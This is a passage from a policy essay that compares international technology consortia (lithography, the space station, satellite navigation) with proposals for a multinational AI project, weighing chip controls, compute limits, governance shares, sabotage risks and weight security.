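The first two forecasts are compatible with commercial production starting much later. An American research centre used an ASML machine to print the first EUV test chips in 2008, eleven years before EUV chips went on sale. If China prints its first chips between 2028 and 2030 and then proceeds at the same pace, it will reach commercial production in 2039–41. At twice the pace, it will get there in the mid-2030s. Unlike ASML, China can copy a design that is known to work, but it also has to replace a network of about 5,000 suppliers.

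Low and colleagues start from ASML's history, so they have only one case for EUV. Their DUV forecast also came out a month before the news of Aishengna's machines, and UBS's earlier dates now look more plausible. For EUV, 2030 seems too early for anything beyond test chips.

### Did the controls create the Chinese programme?

Stanciuc reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that further limits would only make Chinese companies develop their own machines faster. ASML has an interest in saying so, but the timing gives the argument some support. China began a major drive to recruit chip experts from abroad in 2019, the year the United States restricted sales to Huawei and the Dutch withheld the EUV licence. Reuters describes the Shenzhen prototype as the result of a six-year initiative. One person involved said the aim was to remove the United States from China's supply chains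 completely.

The controls also gave Chinese toolmakers customers. A chipmaker that can buy from ASML has little reason to use an inferior local machine, and toolmakers improve their products by working with chipmakers. YMTC, a maker of memory chips, got about half its equipment from American suppliers before the restrictions of 2022 and is now moving to factories equipped mostly with Chinese tools. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese tools rose from about 10 per cent to 35 per cent of the industry's equipment purchases in three years. The government now requires at least half the equipment in new factory capacity to be domestic.

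But China wanted its own lithography industry long before 2019. SMEE, its main lithography company, was founded in 2002, and the government made chipmaking equipment a national research priority in 2006. The Changchun optics institute, which got the light into the Shenzhen prototype's optical system, had completed an earlier EUV research project in 2017. These efforts had little commercial success, and SMEE's most advanced machine in regular production is still suited only to 90-nanometre chips. The controls probably added urgency to a slow programme that already existed.

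The controls have probably sped up China's development of its own lithography machine but delayed the advanced chips it wants the machine for. Three of Reuters' sources said that the restrictions had slowed China's progress towards self-sufficiency for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. These sources have inside knowledge of the project and little reason to overstate the success of US policy. If a Chinese company had received an ASML machine in 2019, it could plausibly have made EUV chips in the early 2020s. If Chinese EUV machines enter commercial use in the late 2030s, the controls will have delayed those chips by about 15 years. Even a Chinese machine ready in 2032 would mean a delay of almost a decade.

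The Netherlands' refusal to allow sales of EUV machines left China to build them or do without. But China can still buy some DUV machines and have the rest serviced, so each new threat to restrict supply lowers r, the reliability of supply in the earlier model, and makes Chinese-made machines more attractive. The case for the MATCH Act is therefore strongest now, while Aishengna makes a handful of machines a year with Japanese parts, and it will weaken if the company can replace those parts.

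## Who is admitted and who is left out: the space station and satellite navigation

A consortium's founders must decide which states to admit, and the choice is hardest when a state could build the technology itself. If they admit it, its engineers learn from theirs, which raises p, the chance that a national programme succeeds. If they exclude it, it must buy the technology, build it or do without. Britain built its own atomic bomb after Congress cut off nuclear cooperation in 1946, and Turkey continued developing its own fighter after losing its place in the F-35 programme, but both had decided, or nearly decided, to build before they were excluded. Whether a state made that decision before or after its exclusion also matters for space stations and satellite navigation.

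### Russia joins the space station

In the early 1990s Russia had more experience of living in orbit than any other country. Its Mir station had been in orbit since 1986, and Russia was planning a successor, Mir 2. The United States had agreed in 1988 to build a station called Freedom with Canada, Japan and nine European countries, but costs kept rising, and in June 1993 the House of Representatives approved the station's budget by a single vote.

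Logsdon and Millar (2001), in *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Human Space Flight*, describe how the two programmes merged. In March 1993 the heads of Russia's space agency and its main spacecraft company suggested a joint station, which they said could save billions of dollars. The Clinton administration had political reasons to agree, since it wanted to support President Yeltsin and feared that unemployed Russian rocket engineers would sell their skills to governments that wanted missiles.

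The main obstacle to a larger Russian role in the space station was Russia's sale of hydrogen-burning engines and their technology to India, which had already brought American sanctions. The United States threatened wider sanctions that would have kept Russia out of the market for launching Western satellites. On 15 July 1993 Russia agreed to follow the rules of the Missile Technology Control Regime and withhold the technology, though it could still deliver engines. The next day NASA signed an agreement to study the larger Russian role.

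In September the United States promised Russia $400 million for its services, and in December Russia accepted an invitation to become a full partner. Some Russian politicians accused their leaders of trading the national interest for American support. The Christian Science Monitor's *Russians Up in Arms About Cancellation of Rocket Deal* put the value of the Indian contract at $350 million.

The module that Russia had built as the core of Mir 2 became part of the International Space Station (ISS), and Russia brought Mir down in 2001. Russia's national programme therefore counts as absorbed. The consortium was only part of the reason, because Russia probably could not have paid for Mir 2 alone. Russia's money problems also delayed the module, which reached orbit in July 2000, about two years late.

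### Engineers, missiles and India's engine

*U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Space*, a 1995 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, predicted that NASA's purchases would keep Russian engineers employed and so discourage them from working on other countries' missiles. NASA paid Russia about $800 million between 1994 and 1998, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Extending NASA's Exemption from the Iran, North Korea, and Syria Nonproliferation Act* (2008).

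The results were mixed. Most of the ten specialists whom Logsdon and Millar consulted in 2000 thought that the companies working on the station had become more careful about exports. But one said that the station employed only a small part of the Russian rocket industry, and that basic missile technology was fifty years old and easy to find. Companies with Western customers already had less need to sell to Iran, so their better record doesn't prove that the partnership changed their behaviour.

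Other Russian organisations did help Iran with training, materials and engine technology for missiles. In 2000 Congress banned most station payments to Russia unless the president certified that Russia was preventing such transfers. Neither President Clinton nor President George W. Bush did so. But in 2005 Congress made an exception for flights on Russia's Soyuz, because the United States planned to retire the Space Shuttle and would then have no other way to reach the station. From the last Shuttle flight in 2011 until 2020, NASA depended entirely on Soyuz to send up its astronauts, so this time the consortium's leader faced the hold-up problem. The price of a Soyuz seat rose from just over $20 million in 2006 to more than $40 million by the time the Shuttle retired, and later to more than $80 million.

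India bore some of the consequences of Russia's admission. FlightGlobal reported that India would get seven Russian engines under the renegotiated contract and planned to develop its own. The Russian engines flew on Indian rockets from 2001, and StratNews Global's *Aryabhata to Gaganyaan* describes them as the "seeds" of the Indian design. India's first attempt to fly its own engine failed in 2010, but it succeeded in 2014. A larger Indian engine helped send a lander to the Moon in 2023.

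The restriction did little to stop Indian missiles. The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026) points out that no country has fielded a missile with a hydrogen-burning engine. India tested the Agni-V, a solid-fuel missile with a range of more than 5,000 kilometres, in 2012, two years before its hydrogen engine worked. The United States' clearest gain from the bargain was Russia's promise about future exports.

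### China builds Tiangong

China never joined the ISS. In October 2007, four years after China first put a person in orbit, one of its vice ministers of science expressed interest in taking part, but the partners did not invite China. In April 2011 Congress barred NASA and the White House science office from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China. The ban is called the Wolf Amendment, after the congressman who proposed it. Congress has kept renewing it, most recently in January 2026, according to Northwestern University's *NASA Compliance Updates*. The ban does not cover multilateral meetings, and NASA can ask for exceptions for projects that pose no risk of passing on sensitive technology.

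China launched the core of its own station, Tiangong, in April 2021 and completed the basic structure late in 2022. Dan Hart, a former space executive, argues in *Should the Wolf Amendment Be Repealed?* (Hart, Cheng and Weeden, 2025) that keeping China out of the ISS strengthened its resolve to build a competitor. Dean Cheng, an analyst of the Chinese military, replies that China had planned a station long before.

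The dates support Cheng's view. On 21 September 1992, China's leaders approved a programme to build a crewed spacecraft, then a small laboratory, then a station. That was more than a year before Russia joined the ISS and almost nineteen years before the American law. According to China Daily's *Program's origin began at symposium in Hebei*, a station had been a goal of an earlier national technology plan. The Jamestown Foundation's *Tiangong-1 Launch Makes China’s Space Station Plans a Reality* reports that Chinese scientists at the time believed a country needed a station to be a major power.

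The programme did not speed up after 2011 either. The government had approved construction in 2010 and aimed to finish around 2020. China planned to launch the core module in 2018, but a rocket failure in 2017 delayed it by almost three years. Anger at the American ban may have helped protect the budget during the delays, but there is no sign that it led China to build the station sooner.

If the partners had admitted China in 2007, it might still have attached its modules to the ISS, as Russia did, and postponed a separate station. But Russia had joined when it was short of money, while China could afford to continue alone and wanted the prestige of owning a station. China's military also ran much of its space programme, so the partners would have risked teaching it something useful. Excluding China therefore removed a chance, though probably a small one, that the ISS would absorb Tiangong.

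China could also start small, which no builder of a giant collider can do. Its first test laboratory, launched in September 2011, weighed 8.5 tonnes. CSIS's *What's Driving China's Race to Build a Space Station?* put the planned station at 60 to 70 tonnes, about a sixth of the mass of the ISS. Spaceflight Now reported that China spent 39 billion yuan (about $6.1 billion) on human spaceflight between 1992 and 2012. A later Spaceflight Now report said the United States had spent almost $75 billion on the ISS by 2013, and that its partners' contributions brought the total to more than $100 billion. The Chinese figure leaves out most of the work on Tiangong, but the gap is large enough to show that a country can match a consortium's basic capability for far less than it would cost to match the whole project.

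Exclusion from the ISS did not cut China off from Russian technology either. One of Logsdon and Millar's specialists called China's Shenzhou spacecraft "clearly an upgrade of the Soyuz". Russia had designed the Soyuz long before the ISS, so the technology did not come from the consortium. But the United States could not isolate China while an important partner in the station was selling it technology.

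Tiangong counts as built and competitive because it lets China do without the ISS, but it has attracted few foreign partners so far. The European Space Agency sent astronauts to train with Chinese crews in 2017, but its head said in 2023 that the agency had neither the money nor the political approval to fly them to Tiangong. Marcia Smith's *First Pakistani Astronaut Enroute to Tiangong* (2026) reports that the first foreign visitor, Muhammad Zeeshan Ali of Pakistan, left on 25 November 2026 for a stay of about a week.

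China's position may soon improve. The ISS costs NASA about $4.1 billion a year, and the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of Risks to Sustaining ISS Operations through 2030* (2024) describes plans to bring it down in 2031. NASA wants privately owned stations to replace it, but it asked companies for proposals only in October 2026, according to Houston Public Media's *NASA is decommissioning the ISS* (2026). If the new stations are late, China's Tiangong could be the only station in orbit, and countries that stayed away from it would have no other station to use.

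### Why Europe did not settle for free GPS

Europe faced a different situation in satellite navigation. The American military pays for the Global Positioning System (GPS) and runs it alone, so GPS is not a consortium. But anyone can use its civil signal for free. President Reagan promised civil access in 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace.

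A GPS receiver measures how long signals take to arrive from at least four satellites. For each satellite i, the measured distance is

ρᵢ = dᵢ + c × b

where dᵢ is the true distance, c is the speed of light and b is the error in the receiver's clock. Four satellites give four equations, enough to find the three coordinates of the receiver and b. Light travels 30 metres in 100 nanoseconds, so the operator can mislead users by slightly altering the timing. Until May 2000 the United States did this on purpose, which limited civilian accuracy to about 100 metres. American and allied forces used an encrypted signal without the added error.

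European officials considered a joint system, but the American military would not share control of GPS. In 1999 the European Commission proposed a separate system, Galileo. The United States said there was no compelling need for it. The Pentagon also objected that Galileo's planned encrypted signal would overlap with a new American military signal, so that American forces could not jam Galileo in a war without also jamming their own signal. European ministers approved Galileo's development in March 2002 anyway. Under an agreement of June 2004, Europe moved its signal and the two sides made their civil signals compatible.

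In the earlier model, free service sets the fee F to zero. But a state that builds its own system can go on using the free one, so building is worthwhile if

p × (V + A − rB) > C

With the original numbers (p = 0.5, V = 100, A = 0, r = 0.8, B = 60 and C = 30), the left side is 26 and the state relies on the free service. If owning the system is worth an extra 30, the left side rises to 41 and the state builds. Perfect reliability would lower it only to 35, so the state would still build. A share in control could make access as useful as ownership, raising B to 100. The left side would then fall to 25 even at the original reliability, and the state would rely on the shared service. The United States already offered its service free but would not share control.

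Europe had good reasons to want a system it owned. Aircraft, telephone networks, power grids and banks were coming to depend on GPS for position or precise time. European governments wanted an encrypted signal that no other country could switch off, and they wanted work for European companies. Galileo was supposed to be ready in 2008, but the plan for private companies to pay most of the cost collapsed in 2007. The EU took over the funding, and initial services began in December 2016. By 2020 it had budgeted more than €10 billion for Galileo and a smaller system that improves GPS signals over Europe.

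Galileo counts as a built and competitive system, although most people use it together with GPS. It was supposed to protect Europe against the loss of GPS, but when Galileo itself failed for about a week in July 2019, few users noticed because their receivers fell back on GPS.

### China's partial membership of Galileo

China joined Galileo in October 2003 and promised €200 million. The EU wanted the money and access to the Chinese market. But it kept the encrypted signal, which mattered most to China's armed forces, for European governments, and it gave China little say over the system. Chinese companies got some contracts, mostly for ground equipment and applications.

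In late 2006 China announced that its own system, BeiDou, would serve the whole world. In April 2007 it launched the first satellite of the new generation, which used frequencies that overlapped with Galileo's encrypted signal. Europe had just moved that signal to satisfy the Pentagon, and now faced a similar problem with China. BeiDou began regional service in 2012 and global service in July 2020.

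China started BeiDou in 1994 and launched three experimental satellites before it joined Galileo, two in 2000 and one in May 2003. Exclusion from Galileo's encrypted signal therefore did not cause the programme. The Chinese military would hardly have relied on a European signal in a war over Taiwan, whatever the agreement had said. Disappointment with Galileo more plausibly affected BeiDou's scale and timing, since China announced a global version three years after joining Galileo and soon lost interest in the European system.

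China's partial membership in Galileo gave Europe some of the disadvantages of both admitting China and excluding it. China could learn from the project but still had strong reasons to build its own system. How much it learned is uncertain. China also bought atomic clocks from a Swiss company that supplied Galileo, which did not require membership.

### Which outsiders could respond

| State and project | What it was offered | Its own programme at the time | Result |
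|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, ISS | Full partnership and payments | Mir in orbit, Mir 2 planned | Absorbed |
| China, ISS | Nothing | Station planned since 1992 | Built and competitive |
| EU, GPS | Free civil signal, no control | Early studies | Built and competitive |
| China, Galileo | Partnership without the encrypted signal | Three experimental satellites | Built and competitive |
| Britain, Galileo after Brexit | Free civil signal | Companies that had built parts of Galileo | Not attempted |

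Except for Europe, the states that built rival programmes had started before anyone turned them away. Europe started only afterwards, but it had its own rocket, an experienced satellite industry and enough money. Control also matters more for satellite navigation than for a space station. A station brings prestige and scientific results, so a state can share one without much risk, but an army that relies on someone else's navigation signal can lose that signal during a war.

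Even a capable state that is shut out of a consortium may decide not to build a rival system, as Britain did. Brexit ended Britain's role in Galileo's secure work, and in 2018 the government began a £92 million study of a British system, which was estimated to cost £3 billion to £5 billion. It dropped the plan in 2020, at least partly because the United States still allowed British forces to use the encrypted GPS signal.

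Most excluded states could not realistically have built a rival programme. More than 80 countries have space programmes, but CSIS counts only three that have put people in orbit independently. Of those three, only China was outside the ISS, so it was the only excluded country that could soon have built a station. Israel, Ukraine and Morocco signed cooperation agreements on Galileo without getting control of it. None of them built a global navigation system, but that is little evidence that the terms they received dissuaded them.

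A state that lacks the means to build its own programme may acquire them later. In 1993 India could not make a hydrogen engine and had no way to retaliate when Russia withheld the technology. It completed a regional navigation system of seven satellites in 2016 and now plans its own space station by 2035.

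## Proposals for a joint AI project and whether AI meets the conditions

A state that wants advanced AI can rent chips and download other countries' models, so it starts from a much better position than India did with rocket engines. Several proposals would still try to keep the most advanced work in one place. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a laboratory that would be the only legal developer of advanced AI. Forethought's plan, "Intelsat for AGI", would bind its members and reward outsiders that held back. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty to stop everyone, including its sponsors, from building AI much smarter than people. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) would leave the work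 to companies and let foreign governments buy shares in them. Seven European states have launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) to depend less on American and Chinese suppliers.

| Design | Who takes part | What it would forbid outside | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (2023) | Any state, perhaps led by the US and China | Training with more than about 10²⁴ operations | Cloud companies block large runs; export controls on chips |
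| Draft agreement (November 2025) | The US and China, then as many states as possible | Training above 10²⁴ operations; research towards superintelligence | Chip tracking, inspections, sanctions, disruption of illegal projects |
| Open global investment, one-company version (2025) | Investors from any country | Nothing by treaty | Governments may deny competitors chips; the company may buy them up |
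| Intelsat for AGI (January 2026) | The US and eight allies; others can buy in | Training above 10²⁷ operations without approval | Oversight of members; loss of AI trade for outsiders that break the limit |
| EFAI (December 2026) | Seven EU states, the European Commission and private investors | No restriction announced | None |

MAGIC is now mainly of historical interest. Its limit of 10²⁴ training operations reflected the frontier models of 2023, and Hausenloy and colleagues left open whether governments would agree to it. By late 2025 anyone could download models trained with more operations than that. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴.

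### Who would control the project

Under Forethought's plan, the United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and decide most questions alone. Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would share 15 per cent. Countries in good standing would get 10 per cent, and investors could buy the other 23. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founders, so any four founders could block one.

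The founders' agreement matters because companies could buy equity but would have no vote. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and only the remaining equity counted, the United States would hold 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5 per cent, just enough for a two-thirds majority on its own. The draft treaty attached to the plan requires only two-thirds of the votes and omits the founders' agreement, so an ally that signed it as written might have no say over the most important decisions.

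The plan also includes physical guarantees. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches. The project would encrypt the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and divide them among the founders. These measures address the hold-up problem better than a promise. Britain got a written veto over the use of the atomic bomb in 1943 and lost it five years later. A kill switch is harder to take away, although the country hosting a data centre might find a way to disconnect it.

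Scher and colleagues' draft agreement resembles the Baruch Plan, except that the most likely rival would help to run it from the start. Anyone could train a model using fewer than 10²² operations, but a developer would need approval and monitoring to use between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep the equivalent of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 hidden chips would take about 18 days to reach the lower limit and five years to reach the upper one.

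Bostrom's model gives foreigners a financial interest in the leading company. A single country might be allowed to own up to 20 per cent of the shares, and even strategic rivals could buy them. Bostrom suggests, as an illustration, that some shares could carry one vote and others 1,000. If a tenth of all shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, a country that owned 20 per cent of the company, all in one-vote shares, would receive a fifth of the profits but hold 0.2 per cent of the votes.

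Earlier consortia suggest that this would satisfy investors better than it would defence ministries. China's investment in Galileo did not stop it from building BeiDou, and Turkey paid for F-35s that it never received. Bostrom recognises the danger of expropriation and proposes that the American government commit by law and treaty to respect the company's property. Placing data centres abroad would also give other governments something to seize if the United States broke this commitment. A version with several competing companies would drop the measures against competitors, so it would distribute the profits more widely but would not prevent rivals.

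### Chips as the controlled input

Chips are the obvious thing to withhold. Only ASML makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and Abecassis and colleagues estimate that China has a fifth as much AI compute as the United States. Chips should also give their suppliers more lasting power than uranium did, because a first bomb takes a fixed quantity of material, while an AI developer needs more and newer chips every year for research, training and serving customers.

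Forethought would make the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany founders because of their place in the chip supply chain. It leaves out Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, to improve the chance that China will join. Taiwan could apply later, and the project would meanwhile ask outside suppliers not to sell to countries that broke its rules. Taiwan would probably agree to such a request, since it relies on American protection. But the consortium would then depend for its most important input on a non-member that China claims as its territory.

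Chips already in use are a harder problem. MAGIC's members would order cloud companies to refuse very large training runs, but this wouldn't affect a government with its own data centre. Scher and colleagues propose sending inspectors to find existing chips, with help from intelligence agencies, records of power use and whistleblowers. They point out that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so a hidden stock doesn't become safer if the world later makes ten times as many.

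### What it costs to compete

The final training run for a frontier model is cheap by government standards. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

An H100 performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take about 70 million hours to perform 10²⁶ operations. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost about $140 million. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 29,000 chips. Buying them would cost about $900 million at the 2025 price given by Scher and colleagues, roughly $500,000 for 16. Newer chips would lower the cost.

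Besides the training run, a rival has to pay for researchers, data, many experiments and enough computers to serve its users. *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint from the Brussels think tank CFG, starts from the premise that Europe's investments are too scattered. In a related proposal, CFG cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models.

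A billion dollars excludes most countries but not China, the EU or a large company. Unlike the builder of a large collider, a newcomer to AI can also spend in stages. It can improve a model that someone else has published, sell the result and use the income to train a better one. High cost, which protected CERN from rivals, is therefore a weak barrier in AI.

Forethought proposes that the joint project raise the barrier to rivals by paying for training runs three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Forethought extrapolates that the largest run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Kaplan's figures suggest that developers have advanced the frontier with much smaller runs than that trend implies, so rivals may not need to match the project's spending to stay close to the project.

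### Why a fixed limit on compute loses force

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. If they save a factor of g every year, a model that takes N operations now will take

N / gᵗ

after t years. Scher and colleagues use g = 3, from earlier research. Ho and colleagues' newer estimate, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), is about 6. For a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today, the difference soon becomes large:

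| Years from now | Operations needed if g = 3 | Operations needed if g = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 7.7 × 10²² |

A limit of 10²⁴ operations would stop a rival from reproducing such a model for only about two and a half years if annual gains are sixfold, or a little over four years if they are threefold.

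Forethought's limit of 10²⁷ is already too high for its purpose. An outsider could train the equivalent of most of the Claude models of 2026 without exceeding it. The plan lets the project lower the limit as algorithms improve, and MAGIC would have done the same. To keep pace with sixfold annual gains, the project would have to cut the limit by about 14 per cent every month, and each cut would outlaw some work that had been legal the month before.

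A lower limit is also harder to check, because smaller runs need fewer chips, which are easier to hide. Scher and colleagues warn that consumer computers would eventually be enough for dangerous work, so they would also restrict research into algorithms. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could keep track of them through interviews and whistleblower programmes. This restriction would be much more intrusive than any rule in Intelsat's or Euratom's treaties, and it would become harder to enforce if AI systems took over more of the research.

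Kaplan's statement supports both sides of the argument about compute. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithms, which weakens the case for a limit on training, but also describes compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two claims are compatible because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments on chips, so a country short of chips can test fewer ideas.

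A limit on the size of one training run leaves a rival free to run thousands of small experiments, and becomes less effective as those experiments succeed. A general shortage of chips, by contrast, slows the experiments, but does little to stop the rival from using methods that others have discovered and published. The savings in the table assume that rivals learn of new methods soon after their discovery. Controls on chips would work best if the leading developers also kept their methods secret.

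### How long the American lead would last

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, roughly the gap that the difference in chips would suggest. If better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of six each year, a developer with a fifth of the compute would be about 11 months behind, though no single company can use all of a country's chips.

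A seven-month lead would be enough for the short pauses Forethought wants, since a project that paused for three months would still be ahead. No one can use the lead this way now, because several American companies share it and any that paused would fall behind the others. A US-led project would therefore have to remove American rivals first, as with AT&T in 1962.

Larger training runs could also lengthen the lead. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, tripling the size of a run has the same effect as about seven months of algorithmic progress, and a tenfold increase the same effect as about 15 months. China would probably respond, but if it did not, the lead might grow to between one and two years.

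Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models. Anyone with suitable chips can run these models, modify them and keep using them whatever the publisher later decides. An outsider that rejects the consortium's terms can therefore still use these free models, which reduces the pressure to join, much as CERN's published results do. But a government that relies on them is still using someone else's technology several months late, and the publisher may stop releasing new versions.

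Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together under a treaty, they expect a third country would catch up in a couple of years.

Members might also leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends four months' notice, about the time it took to build the fastest frontier data centre so far. It assumes that no signatory can switch off another's chips, so the main penalty for breaking the treaty would be a damaged reputation, which might do little to deter a government that thought its rivals were about to reach superintelligence.

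### When governments withhold models

Access to American models became visibly less reliable in June 2026. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6.

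The interruption lasted less than three weeks, but it showed foreign users that an order from Washington could cut off a service they relied on. In the earlier model, the interruption lowered r, the reliability of supply, for every foreign customer. NSAM 338 had a similar effect on Europeans who wanted American rockets.

China has taken a more selective approach. On 16 October its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public, and open-source exports would get simpler licences. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of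 the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The draft would not affect most of the models foreigners now use, but it would give the Chinese government a legal means to hold back the next generation. A country that planned to rely on Chinese models because it distrusted the United States now has to judge the reliability of both governments.

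Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, drew this conclusion at the Paris conference where EFAI began. She said that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* quotes her as saying that Europe should therefore invest where dependency was riskiest.

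The European effort was under way before the restrictions. In February 2025 von der Leyen had announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres, or gigafactories, and called the partnership "akin to a CERN for AI", as EUbusiness reported. The European Commission (2025) also planned a research council through which Europe could pool its resources. The restrictions made the effort easier to justify, as outside pressure did for Chinese lithography.

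### What Europe can build

CERN is a slightly misleading model for these plans, because a successful AI laboratory would produce something that members' companies would want to sell and their armed forces would want to control.

EFAI is also small. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) describes a non-profit laboratory with €800 million of private commitments over five years, or €160 million a year. The states will contribute time on their supercomputers, but Paperjam's *IA* reports that they have not yet decided how much each will provide. This funding would pay for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, but probably not for the years of experiments that the leading companies have already done.

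European developers also depend on the leading country for chips. In July 2026 the EU invited bids for up to seven gigafactories worth €30 billion. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, notes that only about €1 billion of this was committed and that the chips would still be American. Symphonie's sponsors were similarly dependent when they had a satellite but no rocket. Europe has more to bargain with this time because American chipmakers depend on ASML's machines.

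France is also supporting private developers. At the conference, eight companies announced joint projects, including computing capacity that the French AI company Mistral will develop with ASML. If EFAI produces only a modest model, it will rank as built but marginal. Such a model could still be worth having, since Clayton and colleagues found that a small alternative supplier can greatly weaken a dominant one.

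### What members and outsiders would get

Under Forethought's plan, Germany and the Netherlands, which are both members of EFAI, would help to run the American-led project. France would not be a founder, although it built its own bomb, rocket and fighter when it disliked the terms of joint projects. It could buy equity later, along with the rest of the EU. Making France a founder would probably be a small concession for a better chance that it accepted the ban on outside training.

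The contracts would also go mostly to American companies. Forethought proposes that the project hire one or more existing developers, and names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples. The allies would get data centres, orders for chips and chipmaking equipment, and a share of the profits. Mistral's engineers might resent that division of the work, as European satellite makers did when Hughes won Intelsat's orders.

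China would get far less. The project would reserve 10 per cent of its equity for countries in good standing, dividing half of that equally and half by population. With nearly a fifth of the world's people, China could claim about 1 per cent of the project's total equity. It would also get the access, trade and promises that the plan offers every country in good standing. In return, it would have to stop frontier training while only seven months behind.

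China could buy more equity by joining, but it would have neither a founder's veto nor a kill switch. A Chinese government that trusted the United States completely might find the offer attractive, since joining would save the cost of competing. At current levels of trust, r is low, p is high and owning the technology is worth a great deal. The same combination led the Soviet Union to reject the Baruch Plan. Scher and colleagues make a much more serious offer by giving China an equal role in running their agreement, but their plan would require the United States to give up its lead.

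Selling access also carries a risk, because developers can use a model's responses to train a cheaper model to imitate it, a method known as distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Buyers of AI services get examples of what a rival model should do, whereas buyers of reactor fuel learn almost nothing about enrichment. Cheap access for countries in good standing could therefore help them to compete, even if the project never shared its weights.

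### Would rivals sabotage the project?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that if a state tried to monopolise superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the attempt before it succeeded, because a monopoly might leave them defenceless. They might start by spying and secretly damaging training runs, then attack power supplies, and finally bomb data centres. The three expect this threat to deter such attempts, and call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

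A project run by the United States and eight allies could look to China like an attempt at monopoly. Forethought lists cyber attacks, strikes on data centres and even war among the threats that other countries could make against an American project. It proposes giving outsiders enough benefits that they prefer the project to a race. Spreading data centres over several countries might help too, since bombing them would mean attacking several allies at once.

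How much the threat of sabotage would deter anyone depends on whether rivals could detect an emerging monopoly. Satellites can spot a giant data centre but not a better algorithm. If about 29,000 chips can train a frontier model in 100 days, a saboteur would have trouble telling which of many large data centres to attack. The saboteur would also have to attack repeatedly, because a government with a copy of its code and data could restart the training run elsewhere.

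The attacks on Iran's enrichment plants show that states will use force to stop a dangerous technology, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. China would take a much greater risk by bombing a data centre in Texas, as would the United States by bombing one in China. Covert interference is more plausible than open attack, but it would more often delay a project than stop it. The same reasoning weakens the last resort in Scher and colleagues' agreement, which is to disrupt illegal development by force if sanctions fail.

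### Would a joint project leak?

Every additional partner gives spies more people to recruit, as Klaus Fuchs and Abdul Qadeer Khan showed. Hausenloy and colleagues are more confident that a large organisation can keep a secret. They cite the Manhattan Project, whose nature the American military hid even though 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. The military hid the project from the public, but Soviet intelligence had known since 1941 about the British research that preceded it.

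AI is easier to steal than uranium in one respect. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. A thief who has the weights has the finished product, whereas the Soviet Union still needed reactors to make plutonium after its agents obtained a drawing of the plutonium bomb. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways of attacking a developer to get its weights.

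MAGIC's scientists would have worked in isolated groups behind biometric locks, on computers with no internet connection, and could not have taken similar jobs afterwards. Forethought's plan would require at least six of the nine founders to agree before anyone could decrypt the divided weights. This would protect a stored copy, but the project would still have to assemble the weights somewhere whenever it used the model.

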